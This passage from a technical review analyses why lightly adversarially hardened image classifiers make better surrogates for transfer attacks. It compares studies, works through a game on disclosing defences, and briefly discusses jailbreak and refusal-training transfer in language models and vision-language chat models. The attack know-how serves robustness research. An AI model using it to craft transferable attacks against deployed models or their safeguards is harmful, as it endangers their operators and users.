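A larger problem is that the bound is probably too weak to guarantee anything. Zhang and colleagues take $c_G$ to be small. If it is about zero, the bound can exceed zero only when the lowest cosine is above 0.5, because $c_F$ can be no larger than $r$. The average cosine for the ordinary pair above was 0.14. Even if the lowest cosine were 0.14, the bound would be at most about −0.31 with a perfect attack and two perfectly accurate models. Yet untargeted attacks from the ordinary ResNet18 fooled VGG16 71% of the time at 8/255. The theorem shows which quantities could matter, but actual transfer need not rise when the bound does.

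### How adversarial training smooths the loss

A Taylor expansion shows why adversarial training should reduce curvature. Write $g$ for the gradient at a training image and $H$ for the Hessian. For a small perturbation,

$$L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+g^{\top}\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta$$

Adversarial training minimises the largest loss over all perturbations within the training budget $\varepsilon$. Zhang and colleagues assume that the training image is a local minimum of the loss, so that $g$ is zero and only the curvature term remains. The worst perturbation then uses the full budget and points in the direction of greatest curvature:

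$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\tfrac12\,\varepsilon^2\,\lambda_{\max}(H)$$

Adversarial training therefore acts like ordinary training with an added curvature penalty that grows with the square of the budget.

The assumption that $g$ is zero is doubtful. If it were true, single-step gradient attacks would have no direction to follow at these images, yet they work well on ordinary networks. When $g$ is not zero, the slope adds a penalty of about $\varepsilon\|g\|$, which can easily exceed the curvature penalty at small budgets. At a budget of 0.1, the gradient's length has a weight of 0.1 and the curvature a weight of 0.005. Light adversarial training may work mainly by shortening the gradient, which in turn smooths the loss. This is plausible because penalising the gradient's length directly produced some of the smoothest networks in the study.

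Zhang and colleagues supported the case for smoothing with measurements as well as the derivation. The curvature of their hardened networks fell steeply at small training budgets and then levelled off. The penalty keeps growing at larger budgets, but by then there is little curvature left to remove. Meanwhile, the cosine similarity between the hardened surrogates' gradients and those of ordinary targets declined gradually as the training budget rose.

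### A worked example

The following invented figures show how these two trends can produce a peak. In this example, the attacker's success depends on the cosine multiplied by the share of the attack's direction that survives curvature. That share is $1/(1+r\kappa)$, where $r$ is the attack budget and $\kappa$ the curvature, both in arbitrary units. Curvature falls quickly at first, and the cosine falls by 0.03 at each level of hardening.

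| Hardening level | Curvature $\kappa$ | Cosine | Share surviving, $r=4$ | Score, $r=4$ | Score, $r=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.085 | **0.136** |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.83 | **0.117** | 0.133 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.93 | 0.102 | 0.108 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.077 | 0.079 |

*Invented figures. Bold marks the peak in each score.*

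With the larger attack budget, the first level of hardening more than doubles the surviving share and reduces the cosine by only 15%, so the score rises. Between levels 2 and 3, the share grows by about 11% but the cosine drops by 21%, so the score falls.

With the smaller attack budget, the peak comes earlier and hardening helps much less, because curvature weakens a small perturbation less and smoothing has less to correct. This roughly matches the classifier experiments, where light hardening helped a great deal at 16/255 and little or not at all at 4/255. The formula for the share is arbitrary, though, so the example shows that quick gains and steady losses can produce a peak, but not that they do so in real networks.

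### Why the gradients drift apart

Zhang and colleagues suggest that similarity falls because adversarial training changes the data a network learns from. Natural images occupy only a thin region, or manifold, of the space of possible pixel values. Some adversarial examples leave this manifold, and a larger training budget gives them more room to do so. The surrogate then learns from a different distribution of images than the target did, so its gradients point in different directions from the target's.

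The researchers trained networks with data augmentation to test the more general claim that a shift in training data lowers similarity. Cosine similarity with an ordinary VGG16 fell from 0.141 to 0.103 for networks trained on partly blanked-out images, and to between 0.035 and 0.047 for networks trained on mixed images or softened labels. Very light adversarial training, with a budget of 0.01, lowered it by only 0.002.

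These results support the general claim. The one partial exception is that blanking out parts of images made little difference to similarity on ImageNette. The results don't show that off-manifold examples in particular cause the decline under adversarial training. To show that, researchers would have to harden one network only with adversarial examples that stay on the manifold and another with examples that leave it.

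The shift also helps the attacker when the target is hardened. The lightly hardened surrogate had a cosine similarity of 0.178 with a hardened VGG16, compared with 0.131 for the ordinary surrogate. This fits the finding that attacks on hardened targets work better when they are built on hardened surrogates.

### How well the trade-off fits

If smoothness and similarity to the target both matter, improving one at the expense of the other should sometimes make a surrogate worse. Zhang and colleagues' results for label smoothing, which replaces a fully confident correct label with a slightly uncertain one, fit this prediction. Label smoothing made networks smoother but less similar to the target, and attacks transferred less often.

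Mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images, shows the reverse. When the target was trained with mixup, training the surrogate with mixup too raised the cosine from 0.038 to 0.160, but untargeted success fell from 69% to 54%. Mixup mostly made CIFAR-10 networks less smooth, which could explain the drop.

The researchers also compared transfer with the properties of all their surrogates, for each target and attack budget. Similarity correlated with the success rate at 0.59 to 0.92, and smoothness at 0.41 to 0.77. Together, the two accounted for 69% to 92% of the variation. Accuracy on clean images was only weakly related to transfer, though the researchers had deliberately kept every surrogate reasonably accurate.

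The balance between the two factors also shifted as expected on CIFAR-10. As the attack budget increased from 4/255 to 16/255 against DenseNet121, the correlation for similarity fell from 0.88 to 0.59, while the correlation for smoothness rose from 0.42 to 0.70. On ImageNette, similarity had the stronger correlation at every attack budget.

These are correlations across training methods, and each method changes many things about a network at once. Another property that varies with smoothness and similarity could explain the better transfer. A controlled test would vary a surrogate's smoothness while holding its similarity fixed, and vice versa. This is difficult because ordinary changes to training usually affect both.

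### Smooth surrogates without hardening

The strongest evidence that hardening itself may not be essential comes from surrogates trained in other ways. Zhang and colleagues tried two penalties on a network's sensitivity to its input, neither of which requires adversarial examples. An input-gradient penalty adds the length of the loss gradient to the training loss, and a Jacobian penalty does the same with the derivatives of the network's raw scores.

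Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) has a similar structure to adversarial training but perturbs the network's parameters instead of its images:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\|\hat\theta-\theta\|\le\rho}L(\hat\theta)$$

Here $\rho$ limits how far the parameters may move.

| Surrogate's training | Cosine with VGG16 | Success against VGG16 | Success against ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.141 | 71.4% | 79.9% |
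| Light adversarial training | 0.139 | 82.7% | 87.8% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 0.139 | 93.2% | 96.0% |
| Jacobian penalty | 0.185 | 91.3% | 94.1% |
| SAM | 0.196 | 94.1% | 97.5% |
| SAM and Jacobian penalty | 0.219 | 96.6% | 98.6% |

*Untargeted attacks from a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The cosine for light adversarial training is for a training budget of 0.01.*

Every alternative beat light adversarial training against these two targets. The best, which combined SAM with the Jacobian penalty, reached 98.6% against ResNet50, compared with 87.8% for the lightly hardened surrogate. The gap was larger for targeted attacks (85.5% compared with 60.7%). Light hardening therefore seems to be only one of several ways to get a smoother surrogate.

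The comparison is limited evidence against a special role for robustness. Networks with small input gradients are also somewhat harder to attack, so the two input penalties are arguably mild hardening themselves. SAM is a cleaner test because it doesn't perturb the images, but light adversarial training beat SAM on ImageNette at 16/255.

Smoother surrogates don't reliably produce more transferable attacks, so similarity or some other factor must also matter. The input penalties produced smoother networks than SAM, but SAM was usually the better surrogate on CIFAR-10 and usually the worse one on ImageNette. Heavy adversarial training produces very smooth networks, but attacks made on them transfer poorly to ordinary targets.

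It is unclear why SAM should bring a surrogate's gradients closer to those of so many other networks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that attacking one SAM-trained network may resemble attacking a group of networks at once, but they call this speculation.

They also tested vision transformers, which the graded-hardening experiments did not use as surrogates. Versions trained with SAM were better surrogates than the standard ones against all six targets. For one transformer design, the gains ranged from 11 to 32 percentage points, even though the SAM version was less accurate on clean images (80.2% vs. 84.5%). But the standard versions were trained on more data and with heavy augmentation, which tends to reduce transfer, so SAM may account for only part of the gains.

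### Robust and non-robust features

Springer and colleagues base their explanation on what networks learn rather than on the geometry of their loss. They define a feature as a function that takes an image and returns a number for how strongly some pattern appears in it. A small perturbation can easily change the value of a non-robust feature, such as one that depends on faint texture. The value of a robust feature, such as one that depends on the outline of a large object, is much harder to change.

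An ordinary network can use both robust and non-robust features, because both help it classify images correctly. Adversarial training discourages reliance on features that a perturbation within the training budget can change. With a small budget, the network loses only the most fragile features. Springer and colleagues argue that the features it learns instead overlap with those of every ordinary network they tested, even though ordinary networks often share few features with each other. With a large budget, the network no longer uses many non-robust features that ordinary targets still use. An attack prepared on it does not exploit those features, so it transfers less well.

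To test this, the researchers measured whether two images that look alike to the surrogate also look alike to other networks. They used the representation layer, the last layer before the class scores, whose values they treat as the network's features. The experiment had three steps:

1. They chose 10 images to imitate and 990 starting images, all from different classes.
2. For each surrogate, they perturbed every starting image by up to 16/255 so that its representation came as close as possible to that of each of the 10 images. This gave 9,900 pairs per surrogate.
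3. They put both images of each pair into another network and measured the cosine between their representations there.

They did this for the same ten versions of ResNet50 as before and twelve target networks. The table gives the average cosine for five of the targets.

| Target | Training budget 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xception | 0.462 | 0.594 | 0.572 | 0.543 | 0.404 |
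| VGG16 | 0.333 | 0.528 | 0.520 | 0.486 | 0.333 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.672 | 0.726 | 0.706 | 0.679 | 0.584 |
| ViT | 0.066 | 0.195 | 0.206 | 0.203 | 0.086 |
| CLIP | 0.529 | 0.585 | 0.606 | 0.613 | 0.566 |

For Xception, the cosine similarity rose from 0.462 with the ordinary surrogate to 0.594 at a budget of 0.1, then fell to 0.404 at a budget of 5. It rose and then fell for all twelve targets, peaking at about the same budgets as attack success. Comparisons between targets are less informative, because even two unrelated images can have fairly similar representations in some networks.

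The result suggests that attacks from slightly hardened surrogates work by changing many of the target's features together. Attacks from ordinary surrogates may instead depend on a few very fragile features that some targets happen to share.

However, the experiment is a transfer attack that uses the same optimisation method and attack budget as the attacks it is supposed to explain. It differs mainly in targeting a representation instead of a class. If a smoother loss makes perturbations transfer better in general, it could produce a peak in both experiments without the networks' features overlapping any more than before. The matching peaks are therefore weaker evidence of feature overlap than they first appear. Comparing how different networks represent unperturbed images would avoid this problem.

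### Flatness and early stopping

Researchers have also used robust features to explain why early stopping helps. On this view, a network learns mostly robust features first and more fragile ones later, so an early checkpoint resembles a slightly hardened network. Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon tested this idea in *Going Further* (2023) and found evidence against it.

One test of the usual explanation used two altered versions of CIFAR-10 from earlier research, one containing mostly robust features and the other mostly non-robust ones. If the explanation were right, a surrogate trained on the non-robust data should keep improving as it learned those features better, while one trained on the robust data should get worse after some initial learning. Instead, both peaked around epochs 50 and 100 and then declined, much like a surrogate trained on the original images.

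They then reversed the test by training the surrogate on the original images and varying the target's data. Early stopping helped against targets trained on either robust or non-robust features, and the same early checkpoint was best for both.

Gubri and colleagues propose flatness as the explanation instead. A network is in a flat region when small changes to its parameters barely affect the loss, and in a sharp region when they affect it a lot. They measured sharpness by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian with respect to the parameters, not the image. Sharpness dropped abruptly each time they cut the learning rate, at epochs 50 and 100. For all nine targets, transfer peaked between epochs 51 and 55. As training continued, sharpness slowly rose and transfer slowly fell.

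The researchers also varied when they cut the learning rate. When they cut it once, at epoch 50, 75, 100 or 125, the peak in transfer moved with the cut. A cut at epoch 25, before the network had finished its initial learning, produced no similar peak, and with a constant learning rate transfer levelled off. Because the researchers controlled the timing, this is better evidence of a cause than a correlation would be. But cutting the learning rate changes more than sharpness, so the evidence that the learning rate affects transfer is stronger than the evidence that flatness does.

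Surrogates trained directly for flatness, using SAM, transferred better than ordinary ones and didn't need early stopping, which further supports the flatness explanation. A version of SAM that allows unusually large changes to the parameters beat early stopping by up to 47 percentage points.

Flatness concerns changes to the parameters, while smoothness concerns changes to the image. Zhang and colleagues found that encouraging flatness made networks only slightly and inconsistently smoother. Flatness could still help explain why light hardening improves transfer, because, as Gubri and colleagues note, adversarially trained networks tend to be flatter than ordinary ones. But it wouldn't by itself explain why heavier hardening reduces transfer, unless heavily hardened networks became sharp again.

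The experiments of Gubri and colleagues show that early stopping doesn't need robust features to work. This doesn't refute the feature explanation for hardening, because adversarial training is designed to select against fragile features.

### Predictions that separate the accounts

Several familiar findings fit more than one explanation, though the explanations differ in other predictions. A larger attack budget makes smoothness matter more and lets the attacker change more robust features, so either could explain why hardened surrogates gain most at 16/255. Either could also explain why hardened surrogates have an advantage against hardened targets, because the two models have both closer gradients and more features in common.

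**Gradient direction.** If slight hardening gives a surrogate more features in common with ordinary targets, its gradients should probably move closer to theirs before moving away as hardening increases. Zhang and colleagues instead measured a gradual decline in similarity, which favours the trade-off. But they took the gradients at unperturbed images, while an attack visits many points farther away. Measuring the cosine along an attack's whole path would be a fairer test.

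**Unperturbed images.** If feature overlap is the explanation, slightly hardened networks should represent unperturbed photographs more like other networks do. The trade-off explanation doesn't require this. If attacks transferred better but these representations were no more similar, that would count against feature overlap.

**Hardening on the manifold.** Adversarial training that avoids off-manifold examples should remove much of the fall in transferability if those examples cause it. The fall should remain if it occurs because hardened networks don't rely on fragile features, as long as the training still discourages the use of those features.

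Flatness may help attacks transfer, but it is evidently not enough on its own, because making a SAM-trained surrogate smoother with respect to its input can raise their success rate a lot. On ImageNette at 16/255, adding the Jacobian penalty to SAM raised success against MobileNetV2 from 81.0% to 96.6%.

On present evidence, the trade-off is the best explanation of the rise, mainly because surrogates trained to be smooth without adversarial examples do so well. The explanation of the fall is less settled. Diverging gradients and ignored features could both be responsible, and they may partly be the same thing, since once a network stops using a feature, its gradient no longer points towards changing it.

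### Implications for language models

None of these experiments used language models, and some of the explanations would apply to them better than others. The Taylor argument depends on training against the worst perturbation within a size limit. Refusal training seldom does this, so the argument gives no reason to expect that training on a few hundred refusals would smooth a language model's loss. Text also changes in whole words or parts of words, so an attacker can't take the small continuous steps that make curvature matter so much for images.

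The feature-overlap explanation applies more naturally to language models. Two models may represent harmful requests or refusals in similar ways, so an attack that changes those representations in one could also change them in the other. The classifier results cannot show whether light refusal training makes these representations more alike.

Language models could also show a peak for a reason that doesn't apply to classifiers. Attacks prepared on a model that never refuses aren't designed to overcome refusal. Some refusal training gives the attacker refusals to overcome, but a great deal of it may make the model too hard to attack at all. Transfer could therefore rise and then fall as refusal training increases, even if smoothness, flatness and robust features played no part.

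## Surveys of hardened and ordinary image classifiers

The graded experiments changed one network's training budget in small steps, whereas two surveys from late 2025 compared many different networks with little control over how hardened each one was. In both surveys, hardened surrogates were much better than ordinary ones for attacking hardened targets. Against ordinary targets, Awad and colleagues found that hardened surrogates work slightly better than ordinary ones, but Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, found that they work far worse.

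### Thirty-six networks at one training budget

Awad and colleagues adversarially trained 36 networks on ImageNet, including convolutional networks and transformers. They downloaded ordinary, already trained versions of the same designs from TensorFlow's library. They trained every hardened network against perturbations of up to 2/255 per colour value. To save computation, they used "free" adversarial training, which uses each gradient calculation to update both the perturbation and the network.

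Testing all 72 networks against one another would have taken too much computation, so the study used eight surrogates and sixteen targets. The surrogates were small networks of four designs (DenseNet121, EfficientNet-B0, MobileNetV2 and ViT-Tiny), each in an ordinary and a hardened version. The targets were larger networks of eight designs, again in both versions. The study ran an untargeted attack on 2,000 images with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The attack combined momentum with gradients averaged along a path from a black image to the real one, a method that transfers better than PGD between convolutional networks and transformers.

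The table shows the targets' average accuracy with and without the attack. The accuracies under attack are the survey's main figures, and the other columns come from its full results.

| Surrogate | Target | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Points lost | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened | Hardened | 64.3% | 13.16% | 51.2 | 80% |
| Hardened | Ordinary | 78.3% | 26.58% | 51.7 | 66% |
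| Ordinary | Ordinary | 78.3% | 32.88% | 45.4 | 58% |
| Ordinary | Hardened | 64.3% | 48.09% | 16.2 | 25% |

The headline figures don't adjust for the targets' accuracy before the attack. The hardened targets were already 14 points less accurate than the ordinary ones. Attacks from hardened surrogates lowered the accuracy of both kinds of target by almost the same number of points, so the hardened targets lost more only as a share of their original accuracy. Awad and colleagues nonetheless take the 13.16% as a sign that hardened models are especially effective against one another.

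Comparisons between surrogates don't have this problem, because the targets are the same. Attacks from hardened surrogates lowered accuracy more than attacks from ordinary ones did, by about 6 points on ordinary targets and about 35 points on hardened targets.

Hardened surrogates produced stronger attacks than their ordinary versions in all 32 pairings of a surrogate design with a hardened target, and in 27 of the 32 pairings with an ordinary target. Most of the exceptions paired a surrogate with a larger model from the same family. For example, attacks from the ordinary DenseNet121 left the ordinary DenseNet201 with 8% accuracy, compared with 12% for attacks from the hardened version. The choice of design mattered at least as much as hardening. Attacks from the ordinary EfficientNet-B0 left ordinary targets with 23% accuracy on average, lower than the average for three of the four hardened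 surrogates.

The two versions of each network differ in more than hardening. Awad and colleagues used the ordinary networks as their developers had trained them. For the hardened convolutional networks, they used no data augmentation and stopped training early according to the loss on unperturbed held-out images. Augmentation tends to reduce transfer and early stopping can increase it, so these choices could explain some of the 6-point advantage, but they are unlikely to explain the 35-point one.

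To investigate the cause, the researchers mapped which pixels most influenced each version of DenseNet121. In a photograph of an ostrich, the hardened version relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary version relied on feather texture and patches of background. This fits the idea that hardened networks share robust features, but a few example images can't show that those features made the attacks transfer.

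With a single training budget, 2/255, the survey can't show whether lighter or heavier hardening would have made transfer to ordinary targets better still.

### Nine attacks and 181 models

Fenaux and colleagues used models trained by others. The hardened ones came from *RobustBench* (2020), a public benchmark by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues that ranks hardened classifiers and offers many of them for download. The ordinary ones came from two other public collections. Fenaux and colleagues excluded nine models that didn't work with every attack and split the remaining 181 into 18 surrogates and 163 targets. All nine attacks were untargeted. They used RobustBench's attack budgets, 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

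The researchers ranked the hardened models on each dataset by how much accuracy they kept when attacked directly with AutoAttack, then used the least robust, the median and the most robust as surrogates. The table gives the average increase in error rate that the nine attacks caused, in percentage points. This measure excludes the errors the targets make without any attack, so it avoids the baseline problem in the other survey.

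| Dataset and target | Ordinary surrogates | Least robust hardened | Median hardened | Most robust hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 71.43 | 14.72 | 20.85 | 22.23 |
| CIFAR-10, hardened | 2.54 | 7.15 | 9.00 | 8.27 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 33.21 | 5.36 | 8.16 | 7.75 |
| ImageNet, hardened | 1.70 | 3.41 | 4.22 | 4.38 |

Against ordinary CIFAR-10 targets, ordinary surrogates added more than three times as many errors as the best hardened surrogate. Hardened surrogates added more errors than ordinary ones against hardened targets, but all the increases were small.

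The averages include several attacks that hardly worked against hardened targets, and a real attacker would pick a better one. VNI-FGSM, an iterative attack with momentum, added 3.4 points to the error rate of hardened CIFAR-10 targets when it used ordinary surrogates and 17.2 points when it used the median hardened surrogate. None of the nine attacks added more than 4.6 points using ordinary surrogates. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks, which used only ordinary surrogates, underestimated the threat to hardened models by a factor of up to 3.7. Hardening still gave good protection at these budgets. With ordinary surrogates, VNI-FGSM added nearly 80 points to the error rate of ordinary targets.

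The design somewhat favours ordinary surrogates. For each attack, the researchers used the ordinary surrogates named in the original paper where they could, so the inventors had already developed the attack on those models. Nobody had tuned the attacks for the hardened surrogates. This may explain part of the 49-point gap against ordinary CIFAR-10 targets, but probably not most of it.

An earlier test supports the general pattern. *RobustBench* tested how well a single-step attack and ten-step PGD transferred between models in its library, with an attack budget of 8/255. Transfer was weakest from hardened to ordinary networks for every hardened surrogate tested.

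### The surrogate's robustness rank

The three hardened surrogates showed no clear trend against hardened targets. On CIFAR-10 the median one did best on average, and on ImageNet the most robust one did, by a very small margin. Fenaux and colleagues therefore ran a larger test on CIFAR-10. They ranked the 68 remaining hardened models by robustness, divided the ranking into ten equal groups and picked one model at random from each. They used each of the ten to attack all the other hardened models.

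For the nine attacks, the correlation between a surrogate's robustness and how well its attacks transfer to hardened targets was between −0.5 and 0.5. The researchers conclude that robustness is not a significant factor in choosing a hardened surrogate.

Ten models are too few for such a firm conclusion. With a sample that small, a measured correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value from about −0.2 to nearly 0.9. The result does suggest that an attacker couldn't reliably choose a good surrogate by its leaderboard position.

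Rank is also a poor proxy for the training budget. The best entries on the benchmark are variants of standard adversarial training with refinements such as extra data. The top model on an early version of its CIFAR-10 leaderboard was a very large network trained with extra data. It had 67% accuracy under AutoAttack and 92% on clean images, compared with 44% and 87% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. A higher-ranked model may therefore be a larger or better-trained one with much the same training budget, so the ten-model test provides little evidence about the effect of hardening a single network further.

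### Why the surveys disagree about ordinary targets

Both surveys used ImageNet. In Awad and colleagues' survey, attacks made with hardened surrogates lowered the accuracy of ordinary targets by 6 points more than attacks made with ordinary surrogates did. In the other survey, attacks made with even the best hardened surrogate lowered it by 25 points less. The surveys differed in attack budget, strength of hardening and training method.

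The attack budget is probably the most important of these. It was 16/255 in the first survey and 4/255 in the second, and Zhang and colleagues found that light hardening helped much more at the larger budget. Strongly hardened surrogates can also do well at 16/255. In a test by Wang and colleagues, a hardened Swin-B did well against ordinary targets, while PGD images made on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled other ordinary networks only 6% of the time on average. Some of that gap may be due to the two surrogates' different designs.

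The ratio of the attack budget to the training budget may matter more than either budget alone. Awad and colleagues let the attacker change each colour value by up to eight times as much as the surrogate was trained to withstand. The other survey used the benchmark's attack budgets, which developers of hardened models generally aim to withstand. A surrogate that resists most perturbations of a given size leaves an attacker few to try on other models.

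Wang and colleagues' objection to untargeted tests at 16/255 applies here too. Awad and colleagues ran no targeted attacks, so they can't rule out that some of the attacks' success came from damage to the images.

The surrogates also differed in how strongly they were hardened. Awad and colleagues' four hardened surrogates kept between 7% and 14% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack at 4/255, with their ResNet50 at 13%. Two hardened ResNet50s on an early version of the benchmark's ImageNet leaderboard kept 29% and 35% at the same attack budget, even though they were tested with AutoAttack, which is more demanding. All three ResNet50s had clean-image accuracy between about 61% and 64%. By the benchmark's standards, Awad and colleagues' models were only partly hardened.

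The effects of training method and hardening strength are difficult to separate in these surveys because neither varied the method while keeping the strength constant. Awad and colleagues used one low-compute method throughout, while the benchmark's models come from many research groups with different methods, network designs and training data.

Another group could help settle the matter with a fairly simple experiment, using the models Awad and colleagues have released to attack ordinary targets with a budget of 4/255. If the hardened surrogates lost their advantage, the attack budget would be the main explanation; otherwise, the strength or method of hardening would be more likely.

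### Whether the surrogates are past the peak

In the graded experiments, transfer to ordinary targets peaks at small training budgets. The hardened surrogates of Fenaux and colleagues may transfer worse than ordinary ones because their budgets are far past that peak.

The likely training budgets fit this reading. On a CIFAR-10 image, a budget of 8/255 per colour value allows a perturbation with an overall length of up to about 1.7, while Zhang and colleagues saw transfer rise and fall on the same dataset within length budgets of 0.01 to 1. On ImageNet, a budget of 4/255 per value allows a length of up to about 6, while the most hardened network used by Springer and colleagues had a length budget of 5. The two kinds of limit aren't equivalent, because a limit on overall length also allows large changes to a few pixels. Still, models trained to the benchmark's budgets must be far more hardened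 than the surrogates whose attacks transferred best in the graded experiments.

Together, the two CIFAR-10 studies also suggest that transfer peaks at partial hardening. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, light hardening improved Zhang and colleagues' attacks on most of their ordinary targets. In the survey, AutoAttack at the same budget raised the error rate of ordinary targets by 91 points when it used ordinary surrogates, but by only 10 to 14 points when it used the three hardened ones. The studies used different attacks and models, so they are only indirect evidence that a single network would show both effects.

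LGV, one of the nine attacks, continues training the surrogate at a high learning rate and then uses the resulting series of networks to prepare the attack. LGV added 89.5 points to the error rate of ordinary targets when it started from the most robust CIFAR-10 surrogate, while no other attack added more than 27. Against hardened targets it added only 3.8 points, compared with 15.6 for VNI-FGSM. Fenaux and colleagues suggest that the extra training partly undoes the hardening.

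If so, making the surrogate less hardened restored its ability to attack ordinary targets. This should happen if the surrogate was past the peak, but also if there were no peak and transfer simply fell as hardening increased. LGV did slightly better from ordinary surrogates, adding 92.5 points, so its results show no advantage for partial hardening.

One CIFAR-10 result seems to count against this reading, but only weakly. If all three hardened surrogates were past the peak, attacks from the most robust one should transfer worst to ordinary targets. Instead they transferred best, adding 22.2 points on average, compared with 14.7 for the least robust. The evidence is weak because robustness rank depends on network size and training data as well as on the training budget.

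The CIFAR-10 surrogates are probably hardened beyond the level at which attacks transfer best, since an experiment that varied the degree of hardening, on the same dataset and at the same attack budget, found the peak at a much lighter level. The case is weaker for ImageNet. At 4/255, light hardening brought only small gains on ImageNette, so any peak may be small.

Awad and colleagues' surrogates could also be hardened past the point where transfer peaks, even though they beat ordinary ones. Their training budget of 2/255 allows a perturbation length of up to about 3, well above the best budgets found by Springer and colleagues. Transfer can fall far below its peak and still be better than it was without hardening.

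### Matching the target's defence

Fenaux and colleagues conclude that an attacker does better using an ordinary surrogate against an ordinary target and a hardened surrogate against a hardened one.

Both surveys and the graded experiments support the advice about hardened targets, which holds at small and large attack budgets and across designs. In Wang and colleagues' tests, sharing the target's hardening was more useful than sharing its design. At 4/255, their PGD attacks on a hardened ResNet-50 succeeded only 0.4% of the time when generated on an ordinary ResNet-50, but about 7% of the time when generated on hardened networks of three other designs.

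These rates are low partly because the target is hard to fool even with a direct attack, which succeeded 32% of the time. Attacks from the other hardened networks succeeded more than a fifth as often.

Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in a chat model that answers questions about pictures. They kept the language model fixed and changed only its image encoder. Attacks prepared with the ordinary CLIP encoder succeeded 0% to 0.6% of the time when the target used a hardened encoder, while attacks prepared with one hardened encoder succeeded 6% to 12% of the time against another. The attacks were meant to cause any wrong answer, so the test doesn't show whether jailbreaks would transfer in the same way.

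The advice about ordinary targets is less reliable. It holds in the survey by Fenaux and colleagues, but the only alternative to an ordinary surrogate there was a model hardened to roughly the benchmark's standard. Awad and colleagues found the opposite at a larger attack budget, and in the graded experiments, a lightly hardened surrogate usually worked better than an ordinary one.

### What disclosing a defence costs

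If attackers gain by matching the target's defence, a developer who announces that a model is hardened gives them useful information. Fenaux and colleagues estimated its value with a simple game. The attacker chooses an ordinary or a hardened surrogate, and the defender deploys an ordinary or a hardened model. The attacker wants the target's error rate to be as high as possible, and the defender wants it to be as low as possible. For VNI-FGSM on ImageNet, the error rates are:

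| | Ordinary target | Hardened target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary surrogate | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Hardened surrogate | 34.84% | 36.41% |

Whichever kinds of model the attacker and defender choose, one of them can do better by switching. If both use ordinary models, the defender can cut the error rate from 58.16% to 30.01% by hardening its model. The attacker can then raise it to 36.41% by switching to a hardened surrogate. Against that surrogate, the defender does slightly better with an ordinary model, at 34.84%, and the attacker would then switch back to an ordinary surrogate.

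The only equilibrium is a mixed one, in which both sides choose at random and neither can gain by changing its probabilities. Let $q$ be the probability that the defender deploys an ordinary model. The attacker has no reason to prefer either surrogate when

$$58.16q+30.01(1-q)=34.84q+36.41(1-q)$$

This gives $q=6.40/29.72\approx0.215$. Let $p$ be the probability that the attacker uses an ordinary surrogate. The defender has no reason to prefer either model when

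$$58.16p+34.84(1-p)=30.01p+36.41(1-p)$$

This gives $p=1.57/29.72\approx0.053$, so the attacker should use an ordinary surrogate about 5% of the time. The defender should deploy an ordinary model about 22% of the time. The expected error rate is then 36.07%.

With disclosure, the defender first commits to one kind of model and the attacker then responds to it. The error rate would be 58.16% if the defender announced an ordinary model and 36.41% if it announced a hardened one, so the defender chooses the hardened one. Disclosure therefore raises the error rate by 0.34 percentage points, from 36.07% to 36.41%.

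Disclosure did similarly little harm elsewhere. It made the defender worse off in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, but never by more than 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose among the nine attacks, the defender lost 0.18 points from disclosure on ImageNet and none on CIFAR-10.

In the ImageNet example, the cost exists only because the hardened targets are less accurate to begin with. Their error rate without an attack is 28.34%, compared with 24.22% for the ordinary targets. Counting only the errors that the attack adds gives a different game:

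| | Ordinary target | Hardened target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary surrogate | 33.94 | 1.67 |
| Hardened surrogate | 10.62 | 8.07 |

Hardening is now the defender's better choice whatever the attacker does, and the attacker can work that out without being told, so the defender would lose nothing by disclosing it. The original payoffs are still reasonable, because users care about all of a model's mistakes, but those payoffs are calculated as if the attacker had tampered with every image. If the attacker tampered with only half the images, ordinary mistakes would matter more and the defender's loss from disclosure would rise to about 0.6 points.

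The game also assumes that the attacker knows all the payoffs and reasons perfectly. A less sophisticated attacker might use an ordinary surrogate, as most published evaluations have done. If that attacker learned that the target was hardened, they might switch surrogates and raise the error rate from 30.01% to 36.41%, so secrecy would keep the error rate 6.4 percentage points lower. On CIFAR-10, the same switch would raise it from 15.68% to 29.47%. The value of secrecy therefore depends heavily on how much attackers already know about surrogates, and it will shrink as findings like these spread.

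The conclusion changes again with Awad and colleagues' averages as payoffs. Hardened surrogates do better against both kinds of target, so the attacker would use one regardless and disclosure would make no difference. The defender's total error rate would be lower with an ordinary model (73%) than with a hardened one (87%). These figures are for attacks eight times larger than the hardened models were trained to withstand, so they are a poor guide to whether hardening is worthwhile against smaller attacks.

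Announcing a defence also reveals much less than releasing the model's weights, which would give attackers a surrogate identical to the target.

Fenaux and colleagues gave the attacker only ordinary and fairly strongly hardened surrogates. In the graded experiments, lightly hardened surrogates usually worked better than ordinary ones against both ordinary and hardened targets. An attacker with a lightly hardened surrogate would therefore seldom need an ordinary one, whatever the defender disclosed. Knowing that the target was hardened would still help the attacker decide whether to use a more strongly hardened surrogate.

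## Comparisons of released language models as surrogates

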